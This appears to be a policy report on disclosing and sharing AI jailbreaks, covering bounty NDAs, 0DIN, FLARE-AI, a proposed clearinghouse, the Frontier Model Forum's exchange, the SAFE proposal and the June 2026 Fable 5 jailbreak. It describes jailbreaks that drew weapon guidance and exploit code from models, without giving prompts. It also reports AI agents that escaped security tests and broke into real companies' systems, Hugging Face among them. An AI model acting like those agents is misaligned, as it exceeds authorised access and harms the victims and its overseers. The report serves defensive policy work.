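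The companies have good reasons to ask for secrecy. A participant may be testing a safeguard before its release, and a leak would give attackers a head start. A jailbreak that has been fixed on one model may still work on others, and any weapon instructions in the report remain dangerous after the fix. An NDA gives a company a legal claim against a participant who publishes early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm.

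These reasons justify keeping prompts and answers secret for a long time. They are weaker reasons for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it. After the fix, these facts give attackers little help, but customers and regulators need them to judge the company. The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would let researchers notify governments and other affected companies, and give a general account of the jailbreak once it is fixed.

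Permission to notify other companies matters most to a researcher whose jailbreak works on four models. Current NDAs leave it legally unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to OpenAI may also warn Google. The researcher could report first to the companies that don't require an NDA and only then sign one, but might lose the bounty if the programme pays only for previously unreported flaws.

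OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves more freedom to disclose flaws they find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to inform authorities or the public without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company aims to share details of the most serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or once a patch is out. A software patch lasts longer than a typical jailbreak fix, which could justify a longer embargo for jailbreaks, but permanent silence about a jailbreak's existence seems harder to justify on those grounds.

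Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a biological-weapons bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their report. One wrote that the work matched their interests but the NDA was "a lot to ask". The company loses any skilled tester who stays away, though forum comments don't show how many do.

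The companies also grade reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, has found that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both men look for jailbreaks, so they describe the system from the finder's point of view.

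### Companies that turn jailbreak reports away

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. More than a third of the companies had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and 8 of those excluded reports about them. By contrast, 10 policies mentioned model extraction (copying a company's model by querying it), and 9 of those accepted reports about it. The difference may arise partly because model extraction harms the company that owns the model, while jailbreaks mostly harm other people.

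According to Piao and colleagues, Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks include that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not if the chatbot gives weapon instructions, which endanger other people. The second is true of jailbreaks in general, and a company that paid for every one could face an endless stream of claims. But it could limit payment to universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic does.

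Google relies on complaint tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. A user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. The other tool is a legal form where the user explains why the answer is unlawful in their country, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools deal with individual answers and have no place to describe the jailbreak method, which Google's engineers would need to know to block it.

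Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. xAI gave a separate email address for model problems, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. His report contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a massively destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the jailbreak still works, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

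Companies may also have a legal reason for not answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point to OpenAI's support in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI retreated after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. None of this shows why xAI didn't answer. Ignoring reports also carries legal risk, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and could produce it in court after an attack.

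### Legal protection and Anthropic's open channel

Researchers face legal risks too. Asking a model for dangerous content violates the developer's usage policy, even if the researcher intends to report the answer. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the rest.

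A bug bounty programme's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. The public bounty terms that Anthropic posted on 7 May 2026 put jailbreaks out of scope and asked finders to email them to a separate address. Their safe harbour protects people who research and disclose flaws "in accordance with this Policy", and Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. A researcher who emailed a jailbreak was following Anthropic's instructions, but couldn't be sure the safe harbour applied. Anthropic's promise doesn't bind OpenAI, Google or SpaceXAI, so someone who tests all four companies' models needs protection from each, and no company can promise that a public prosecutor won't bring charges.

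After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a clearer route for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks, through a programme on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once the timing is agreed, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. A universal jailbreak would qualify only if it gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. If it unlocks only help with biological weapons, the researcher has to use the bounty or the email address.

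Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure led Anthropic to open the cyber channel, since CBRN jailbreaks are no less serious. The timing supports this view. But a weapon recipe can't be patched the way a software flaw can, which is a good reason to be stricter about the model's answers in a CBRN channel. Anthropic could still drop the rule against telling other companies about the jailbreak method.

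### Selling the report to 0DIN

0DIN, run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, buys reports about many companies' models. Under the terms that 0DIN updated on 2 October 2026, a sale goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher sends a short summary and a list of affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN replies with a likely price range.
2. If the range is acceptable, the researcher sends the full details, and 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks.
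3. The two sides sign a contract. 0DIN pays within 30 days, after seeing government photo identification.
4. 0DIN tries to contact the affected company with an overview. The company can ask for the full report.
5. 0DIN publishes the details once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

The first step lets a researcher learn roughly what a jailbreak is worth without revealing it. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, while Anthropic's 2025 programme offered up to $25,000. 0DIN accepts only unreported flaws, so a researcher who warns the affected companies first may lose the payment.

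0DIN gives the maker of an application built on a model up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw in that application. It sets no deadline for flaws in the models themselves, which avoids exposing a jailbreak that still works but lets the slowest large company keep a report hidden for years.

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* counts 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones. The page says customers get "hundreds of days of early access". According to the description of the 0DIN threat feed, anyone with a free account can see basic data about the reports and download packs of test prompts for scanning tools. Paying customers also get sample prompts with the models' answers and can export findings in bulk.

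A bank that runs a chatbot can use this material to test and strengthen its defences, and it might otherwise wait years for a public report. But a customer could also use the prompts to attack. Product Hunt's launch listing, *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, recommended the feed to both defensive and offensive users, the latter including people who attack systems with the owner's permission. 0DIN describes login security, permission groups and rate limits for the feed, but doesn't describe vetting customers as Microsoft does for MAPP. If the feed had 50 customers, each with a 2% chance of leaking a given report in a year, the chance of a leak over 300 days of early access would be about 56%.

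Zero Day Initiative, an older business of the same kind, tells its customers less than 0DIN does. Its *Upcoming Advisories* gives the vendor, severity and deadline for each of 697 unpublished software flaws. Customers get filters that block attacks before the details become public. 0DIN already writes detection rules for the jailbreaks it buys, so it could send most customers only those rules until the affected companies have fixed their models. Those customers would find it harder to test their own systems, and the rules would miss some reworded jailbreaks.

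0DIN also has a commercial interest in secrecy, because customers pay to see hidden reports and 0DIN decides when to publish them. There is no evidence that it delays publication for this reason. A fixed date for an outside review of each hidden report would make it easier to check whether 0DIN does.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of many forms

A researcher who doesn't want an NDA or a contract can publish a jailbreak openly, as many do on X. Publishing is free, brings credit and may force a quick fix, but attackers can copy the jailbreak before any company has responded. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is meant to make private reporting nearly as easy as publishing.

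Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make reports public, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC would have had to fill in about 30 required fields on four forms, and the companies' forms might have excluded the jailbreak anyway. Many researchers didn't know these channels existed.

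The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers wanted a short form because a long one would discourage people, but the companies wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the user had reached it through an app or directly. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only those that fit the case.

The form has eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. In the second, the researcher identifies the affected system and can add contact details. Later steps cover topics such as impact, evidence and plans to publish. In the last step, the researcher downloads a machine-readable report and can send it to any of dozens of companies, security agencies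 and databases.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers. If a report mentions Gemini and Claude, it suggests both developers. The design gives developers the full technical details and gives public databases only what is safe to publish, which is a simple form of tiered access. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so someone who broke in wouldn't find a collection of old reports. But each recipient gets its own copy, so it is safer to select only the affected companies than to select every recipient.

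If the researcher answers yes to the question about child abuse material, FLARE-AI blocks the report and explains where to take it. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems gave any guidance about such material. Child-safety experts had suggested a second track, in which the evidence would go to NCMEC or the IWF and a report without prompts or images would go through FLARE-AI. Blocking the report is legally safer, but the developer may learn of the problem later, or not at all if the researcher gives up.

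There is no similar check for weapon recipes. If a researcher attaches a model's answer as evidence and the answer is correct, every recipient then has the recipe. Barton-Cooper redacted his screenshots before sending them to xAI. FLARE-AI could ask everyone to do the same and let a specialist request the full answer if necessary.

Little is known about how much people use FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues report its use only in test sessions, where security researchers filed reports about flaws they had already found. They leave it to later work to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Several organisations have promised to receive reports from it, but this doesn't oblige them to act on the reports.

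### Testing the proposed clearinghouse

FLARE-AI delivers reports, but nobody there checks or grades them, and nobody sets an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do all of this. It would have four functions:

- Take in reports all year round from users and researchers whose identity it has checked.
- Grade every report on the same scale, with outside specialists to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct.
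- Notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo, and help the companies share defences.
- When the embargo ends, pay and credit the finders, help them publish, and release statistics on each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took.

The AI companies would pay the bounties, which needn't cost much. A hundred universal jailbreaks a year at $25,000 each would come to $2.5 million. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay for staff, secure computers and weapons specialists, which could easily cost more. If each company's share of the costs depended on the number of serious jailbreaks in its models, it would have a reason to dispute every severity grade. Basing the share on its number of users would avoid that.

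Bounties would also attract people who make slight variations of one jailbreak and report each separately. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system. Anthropic's terms for ordinary software flaws offer a model, since under them the company pays one bounty for all flaws with the same underlying cause. Deciding whether two jailbreaks have the same cause would take judgment, and finders would need a way to appeal the decision.

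Under the proposal, the clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report. Like 0DIN and the Zero Day Initiative, it needs to know whom it is paying. But someone who reports a jailbreak already knows how to use it, so refusing an anonymous report protects nobody and may lead the person to publish instead. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying for them. It should vet people far more strictly before giving them anything, such as access to shared data on other jailbreaks.

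It is less clear what would make a company act. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline puts pressure on software vendors, but a clearinghouse that published a working CBRN jailbreak would endanger the public to punish the company, so the company might not believe a threat to publish. The clearinghouse could safely publish less, such as the fact that a named model had a severe jailbreak that was still open after 60 days. This would embarrass the company, but it would also tell attackers which model to try.

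A government could apply more pressure by requiring companies to answer reports or fix severe jailbreaks within a set time. Without such a rule, the clearinghouse would depend on companies choosing to join, and those that now ignore reports have the least reason to join. A dated notice from an independent body would be strong evidence that a company knew of a danger. The risk of liability would give companies that joined a good reason to act on every notice, but it might also lead lawyers to advise companies not to join.

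Finally, the clearinghouse would have to store working jailbreaks while companies fixed them. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The size of the collection depends on how fast the companies work. If *a* reports arrive each month and a fix takes *m* months on average, the store holds about

*a* × *m*

unfixed jailbreaks at any time. With 20 reports a month and fixes that take three months, that is 60. If fixes took two weeks, it would be about 10. A jailbreak that affects several companies counts as unfixed until the last of them has dealt with it, so one slow company can make the store much larger and more tempting to steal.

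The clearinghouse could delete dangerous answers as soon as a specialist has checked them, and keep prompts for unfixed jailbreaks on computers with no internet connection. It would have to keep the prompts even after a fix if it wanted to retest later models and help companies train classifiers. Those old prompts would still be worth stealing, because some of them would keep working on downloadable models.

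## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement among AI companies

A company that learns of a jailbreak from an outside researcher or its own testers can also warn its competitors. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange such findings through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they belong to. The agreement is voluntary, so each company decides what to pass on.

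### What members may share and how they may use it

The Forum was already arranging some warnings before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. Its staff then spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what else members could exchange, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They settled on three categories:

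- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or interfere with how it works, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are dangerous abilities, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum kept the list short so that findings would reach the teams who build the defences. Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes:

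| Permitted use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Recognising attackers and building profiles of them |
| Safe development | Training a model to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety tests and practice attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Studying risks and supporting independent tests |
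| Safety guidance | Writing internal safety policies |
| Monitoring | Noticing misuse, break-ins or odd behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing flaws in the company's own systems |

If Anthropic shares a set of jailbreaks that work on Claude, Google may run them on Gemini and train a classifier on the ones that succeed. Google's sales staff may not use them to show a bank that Claude is easier to jailbreak than Gemini, because none of the agreement's nine permitted purposes covers winning customers.

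Other cases are harder to police. If a report on the hacking ability of a rival's model explains how the model acquired it, an engineer who reads the report can't forget the explanation when they return to work on a commercial coding product. A company could keep its safety staff separate from its product teams, but many of the people who can fix a jailbreak also train the model. The Forum hasn't explained how it would detect a forbidden use or what it would do about one.

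### What the companies exchanged in the first year

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared security flaws, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories" (collections of jailbreaks) by February 2026. A repository is more useful than a single report for testing new models, but it would also do more harm if it leaked.

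The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance on which dual-use prompts models should answer, along with datasets for testing the models. Dual-use prompts are requests that could have a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question about how a virus enters human cells might come from a biology student or from someone planning an attack. When companies agree on how to handle such prompts, it is harder for a user who is refused by one model to find a more permissive one.

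In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gave no example. It hasn't published how many findings members shared, how long they took to fix them, how often a company refused to share something or whether anyone broke the rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three public updates in the agreement's first fifteen months. Outsiders can't tell how often the six companies exchange jailbreaks. They also don't know whether the Forum keeps its own copy of the repositories, which would add a seventh place they could be stolen from.

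Some secrecy is necessary, but yearly totals and a typical time to fix would hardly help an attacker. NCMEC publishes detailed figures about abuse images without revealing the images themselves. Slow fixes would embarrass the companies that fund the Forum, which gives it a reason for silence unrelated to information hazards. Publishing a combined figure for all six companies would at least show whether the arrangement works, without singling any of them out.

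### Plans to admit other companies and governments

In February the Forum announced that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI, and would set up channels with governments where needed. In May it was still "working to expand". Its director told a House subcommittee in June that it had six members, the same ones that signed in 2025 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As of 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no new participants and included none of the promised detail on dual-use prompts. A trial may have begun quietly, but on the public record the expansion was still a plan.

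The agreement covers only Forum members, but jailbreaks also work on other companies' models. Of the eight companies whose chatbots were affected by the Inception jailbreak, five belong to the Forum. The Forum could have used the agreement to warn Microsoft, a member missing from CERT/CC's list of notified vendors, but not the non-members DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

Meserole favours building on existing channels with governments over creating new ones, which would take longer. Many developers already have voluntary arrangements with American agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But if six companies each report a similar jailbreak in their own terms, officials have to work out for themselves that the reports describe one problem.

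### Why competitors share or hold back

A company that only receives findings gets most of the benefit of the agreement with little effort. In an invented example with six companies, suppose that sharing a finding takes staff time and legal review worth 2 units, and that the finding is worth 1 unit to each of the other five companies. If all six share one finding each, every company gains 5 − 2 = 3. A company that withholds its own finding and reads the other five gains 5, but if all six withhold their findings, none of them gains anything.

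With *n* companies, a benefit of *b* to each recipient and a cost of *c*, a company that shares alongside all the others gains

(*n* − 1)*b* − *c*

and always saves *c* by holding back. What can prevent this free-riding is that the companies deal with one another again and again. If the other five stop sharing with a free-rider, it loses 3 units in each later round after saving 2 once. This works better among six companies than among a hundred, because the others will soon notice if one never contributes. But they also have to tell a company that is hiding its findings from one that has none.

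Companies also have selfish reasons to share. A serious attack using one company's model could lead to stricter rules for all of them, and a company that shares a jailbreak may get a better fix in return.

Trade secrets give companies a stronger reason not to share. A report on a dangerous capability can reveal what an unreleased model can do and perhaps how its developer trained it. A report on a jailbreak usually reveals less, though it does show which safeguard failed. Companies may therefore share jailbreaks much more readily than capability findings, even though a capability finding could give other companies months to prepare.

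Antitrust law is another worry, because it forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to violate it, since doing so doesn't affect prices or the supply of models. But if the six companies learned that a new ability was dangerous and agreed to delay every model that had it, they would be restricting supply together, which might violate the law even if their reason was good. Each company could decide on its own to wait, but would risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't. The Forum says its procedures comply with antitrust law. Meserole nevertheless asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under that law and export controls, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government.

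Companies also fear that sharing a finding will oblige them to report it to a regulator. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, a formal notice that a company sends to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It told a workshop held by NIST in May that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum). It argues that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report, which is plausible. Suppose Meta learns about a jailbreak from OpenAI, tests it and finds that it works on its own model. If that knowledge starts a legal deadline for reporting it, Meta's lawyers may prefer not to receive the next warning.

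But the argument could also be used to excuse too much. If an attacker has already used the jailbreak to cause harm, a company should still have to tell the authorities, even if it has told five competitors. A law could require companies to report harm from a jailbreak, regardless of who already knew about the jailbreak or how, and leave jailbreaks that have caused no harm to voluntary channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, also considers how thresholds for mandatory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels.

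### The exchange on copied models

In April 2026 the Forum became involved in a partly commercial dispute. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors who copied their models (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)). The copying method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more powerful, model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation when someone does this covertly or against the terms of the model's owner.

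Sharing helps detection because each company sees only its own traffic. A customer who asks a model to explain thousands of solutions to math problems may be collecting training data or running an honest experiment. If the same group of accounts does this at three companies, copying becomes more likely. Sharing also makes it harder for a copier blocked by one company to continue at another.

This can be considered a safety problem because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases it for download, anyone can use those abilities without restrictions. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be "ineffective without a parallel effort to address adversarial distillation". That seems too strong, since a hospital that repairs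 its software is better protected whichever model an attacker uses.

The commercial interest is equally clear. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the exchange mainly as a defence against industrial espionage. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers as long as the researchers aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. That condition protects the original developer's business, but a researcher who meets it could still release a dangerous model.

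The Forum's own distinction has a similar weakness because it depends partly on permission. Its definition counts distilling an openly licensed model as authorised, even if the developer leaves out the safeguards and the result is as dangerous as a stolen copy. A start-up that breaks a chatbot's terms of use by copying its writing style, but adds strong safeguards, puts hardly anyone at risk.

Members could share technical signs of copying and leave out prices, sales and the names of ordinary customers. This is more practical than trying to separate the two aims by sharing only cases in which someone copies a capability of concern. The Forum lists mathematics, coding and general reasoning among the usual targets, and these skills are useful for both ordinary products and attacks, so almost any large copying campaign would qualify. Each company should also decide alone whether to block an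 account, because competitors who jointly refuse to serve a rival risk an antitrust case. Meserole said legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Some analysts think companies can't solve the problem alone. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls industry defences necessary but insufficient and argues for government action, including export controls on the chips that large-scale distillation requires. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues for intervention to keep copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, but also mentions the economic basis of American leadership in AI. National security and the companies' profits are hard to separate in these arguments too.

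The exchange also makes it harder for the Forum to serve as an intermediary for the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. DeepSeek received a warning about Inception from CERT/CC, which has no such dispute with it, but it would have reason to distrust a warning from the Forum, which helps its accusers track it.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

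A much larger group proposed its own arrangement in August 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software) had broken out of security tests and attacked real companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July, has more than 120 members and wants to create a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect reports of such incidents. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, during a test.

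Under the draft, members would have to report an agent that enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

1. Warn the affected organisations as soon as possible.
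2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish the preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. Report on repairs within 90 days.

These stages partly answer the Forum's objection that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, since nobody has to explain the cause in the first four days. A company would also have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

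| | Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six AI developers | Developers, users of AI, cloud providers, researchers and others |
| Information | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
| Duty to share | None | Yes, for members |
| Governments | No part in the agreement so far | Observers without control |
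| What the public gets | Occasional updates | Factual reports, tests and security advice |
| Status | In use since 2025 | Open for comment in early September 2026 |

Near misses could be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although others who run similar systems need to know about it (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Krell also pointed out that such behaviour often has no patch, so procedures designed for software flaws fit it badly.

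SAFE's designers modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which gives them a strong reason to be frank. SAFE can't offer similar protection, because a private group can't stop a regulator or an injured customer from using a company's report against it. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies find it easier to support a draft than to report their own failures.

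The Alliance also lacks some of the companies it most needs, as Muncaster (2026) pointed out in July in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Amazon joined on 4 August and Microsoft contributes tools, so the Alliance overlaps with the Forum. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, weren't among the contributors in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If they stay out, SAFE will have to rely on victims such as Hugging Face, who know what an agent did to their systems but not what its operator had told it to do.

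### A small closed group or a wide open one

At the illustrative leak rate of 2% per recipient, a jailbreak shared with all six Forum members would have an 11% chance of leaking, and one shared with a group of 120 would have a 91% chance. SAFE would avoid most of this risk by keeping the first reports confidential and publishing only lessons from them. An organisation can therefore have many members while letting very few people see the dangerous material. This approach suits agent incidents, because outsiders can learn from them without the exact prompts, but an AI company that wants to block a jailbreak usually needs the prompts, or at least a classifier trained on them.

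A small group can also act faster and knows its members better, but it leaves out developers whose models the public uses. Admitting SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to the Forum's exchange would raise the chance of a leak from 11% to about 17% if each were as reliable as the present members. If DeepSeek instead had a 50% chance of passing the material on, because Chinese law might oblige it to, the overall chance of a leak would be about 57%. One recipient with a legal duty to disclose can add more risk than all the others together, so it makes sense to decide on each member separately and to send some of them less material.

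Meta's membership shows that the Forum doesn't exclude companies for releasing open-weight (downloadable) models. But a jailbreak warning does little for a model that is already public, and users can train its safeguards away anyway. Developers of these models would benefit more from learning before a release that their model has a dangerous ability. The Forum could run its members' tests on an unreleased model and return only the scores. The developer would then know whether to delay the release or remove some of the training data, without receiving any hazardous prompts.

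The same service could be offered to Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. GLM 5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browser software, and an exchange limited to American companies did not stop anyone from downloading it. A Chinese company might refuse to give an unreleased model to a body its competitors run, especially one that is also helping them find copied models. A neutral tester, or software that the company could run itself and that keeps the questions encrypted, would have a better chance of being accepted. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and governments to join without mentioning any national restriction, but SAFE is designed to study incidents after they happen.

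Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another small organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to a government regulator that can overrule it.

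The new authority would write rules on how developers report safety incidents, which the Forum has not done. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the founders could use those standards to keep competitors out. The authority would be easier to trust if it published the capability threshold in advance and let someone other than the three founders decide whose models had reached it.

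## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had agreed to share jailbreaks through it. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model, and the finding reached the White House. There was no agreed body to judge how serious it was. The US government imposed export controls that took the model offline for nearly three weeks, while experts argued over whether the finding was dangerous at all. Anthropic, and later the Forum, responded by proposing severity scores for jailbreaks.

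### From release to withdrawal and back

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

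| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| By 15 June | Katie Moussouris, an outside expert, publishes her view of the findings |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
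| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Press reports are the main source on how the finding reached officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states only that the government "became aware of" a report by Amazon researchers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the directive by raising concerns with the White House. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* also mentions a reported call from Jassy, as well as officials' concern about Chinese access to Mythos.

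*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, while Anthropic mentions only Amazon. The paper also reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

The directive took effect immediately and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. By its wording, the directive also excluded foreign staff who could have worked on a fix and the British government testers at AISI. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's documentation that these testers had found a jailbreak within hours.

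When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

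### Three accounts of the finding

The administration published little of its case. It described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios anonymously that the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proof-of-concept code.

The argument for acting quickly was reasonable. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the bypass had opened those abilities to everyone, attackers could have collected new flaws every day that Fable 5 stayed online, and nobody could have taken that knowledge back. This argument supports a short suspension better than a long one, because specialists can test a reported jailbreak while the model is offline.

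Anthropic first called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and complained that it had only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the report, it confirmed that the technique had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When it gave the same tasks to weaker models, many of them, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write code demonstrating the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

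Anthropic explains the bypass by how it sets its classifiers, which block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to give a blocked answer that isn't dangerous. Anthropic made the safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says every jailbreak reported by the end of June fell within it.

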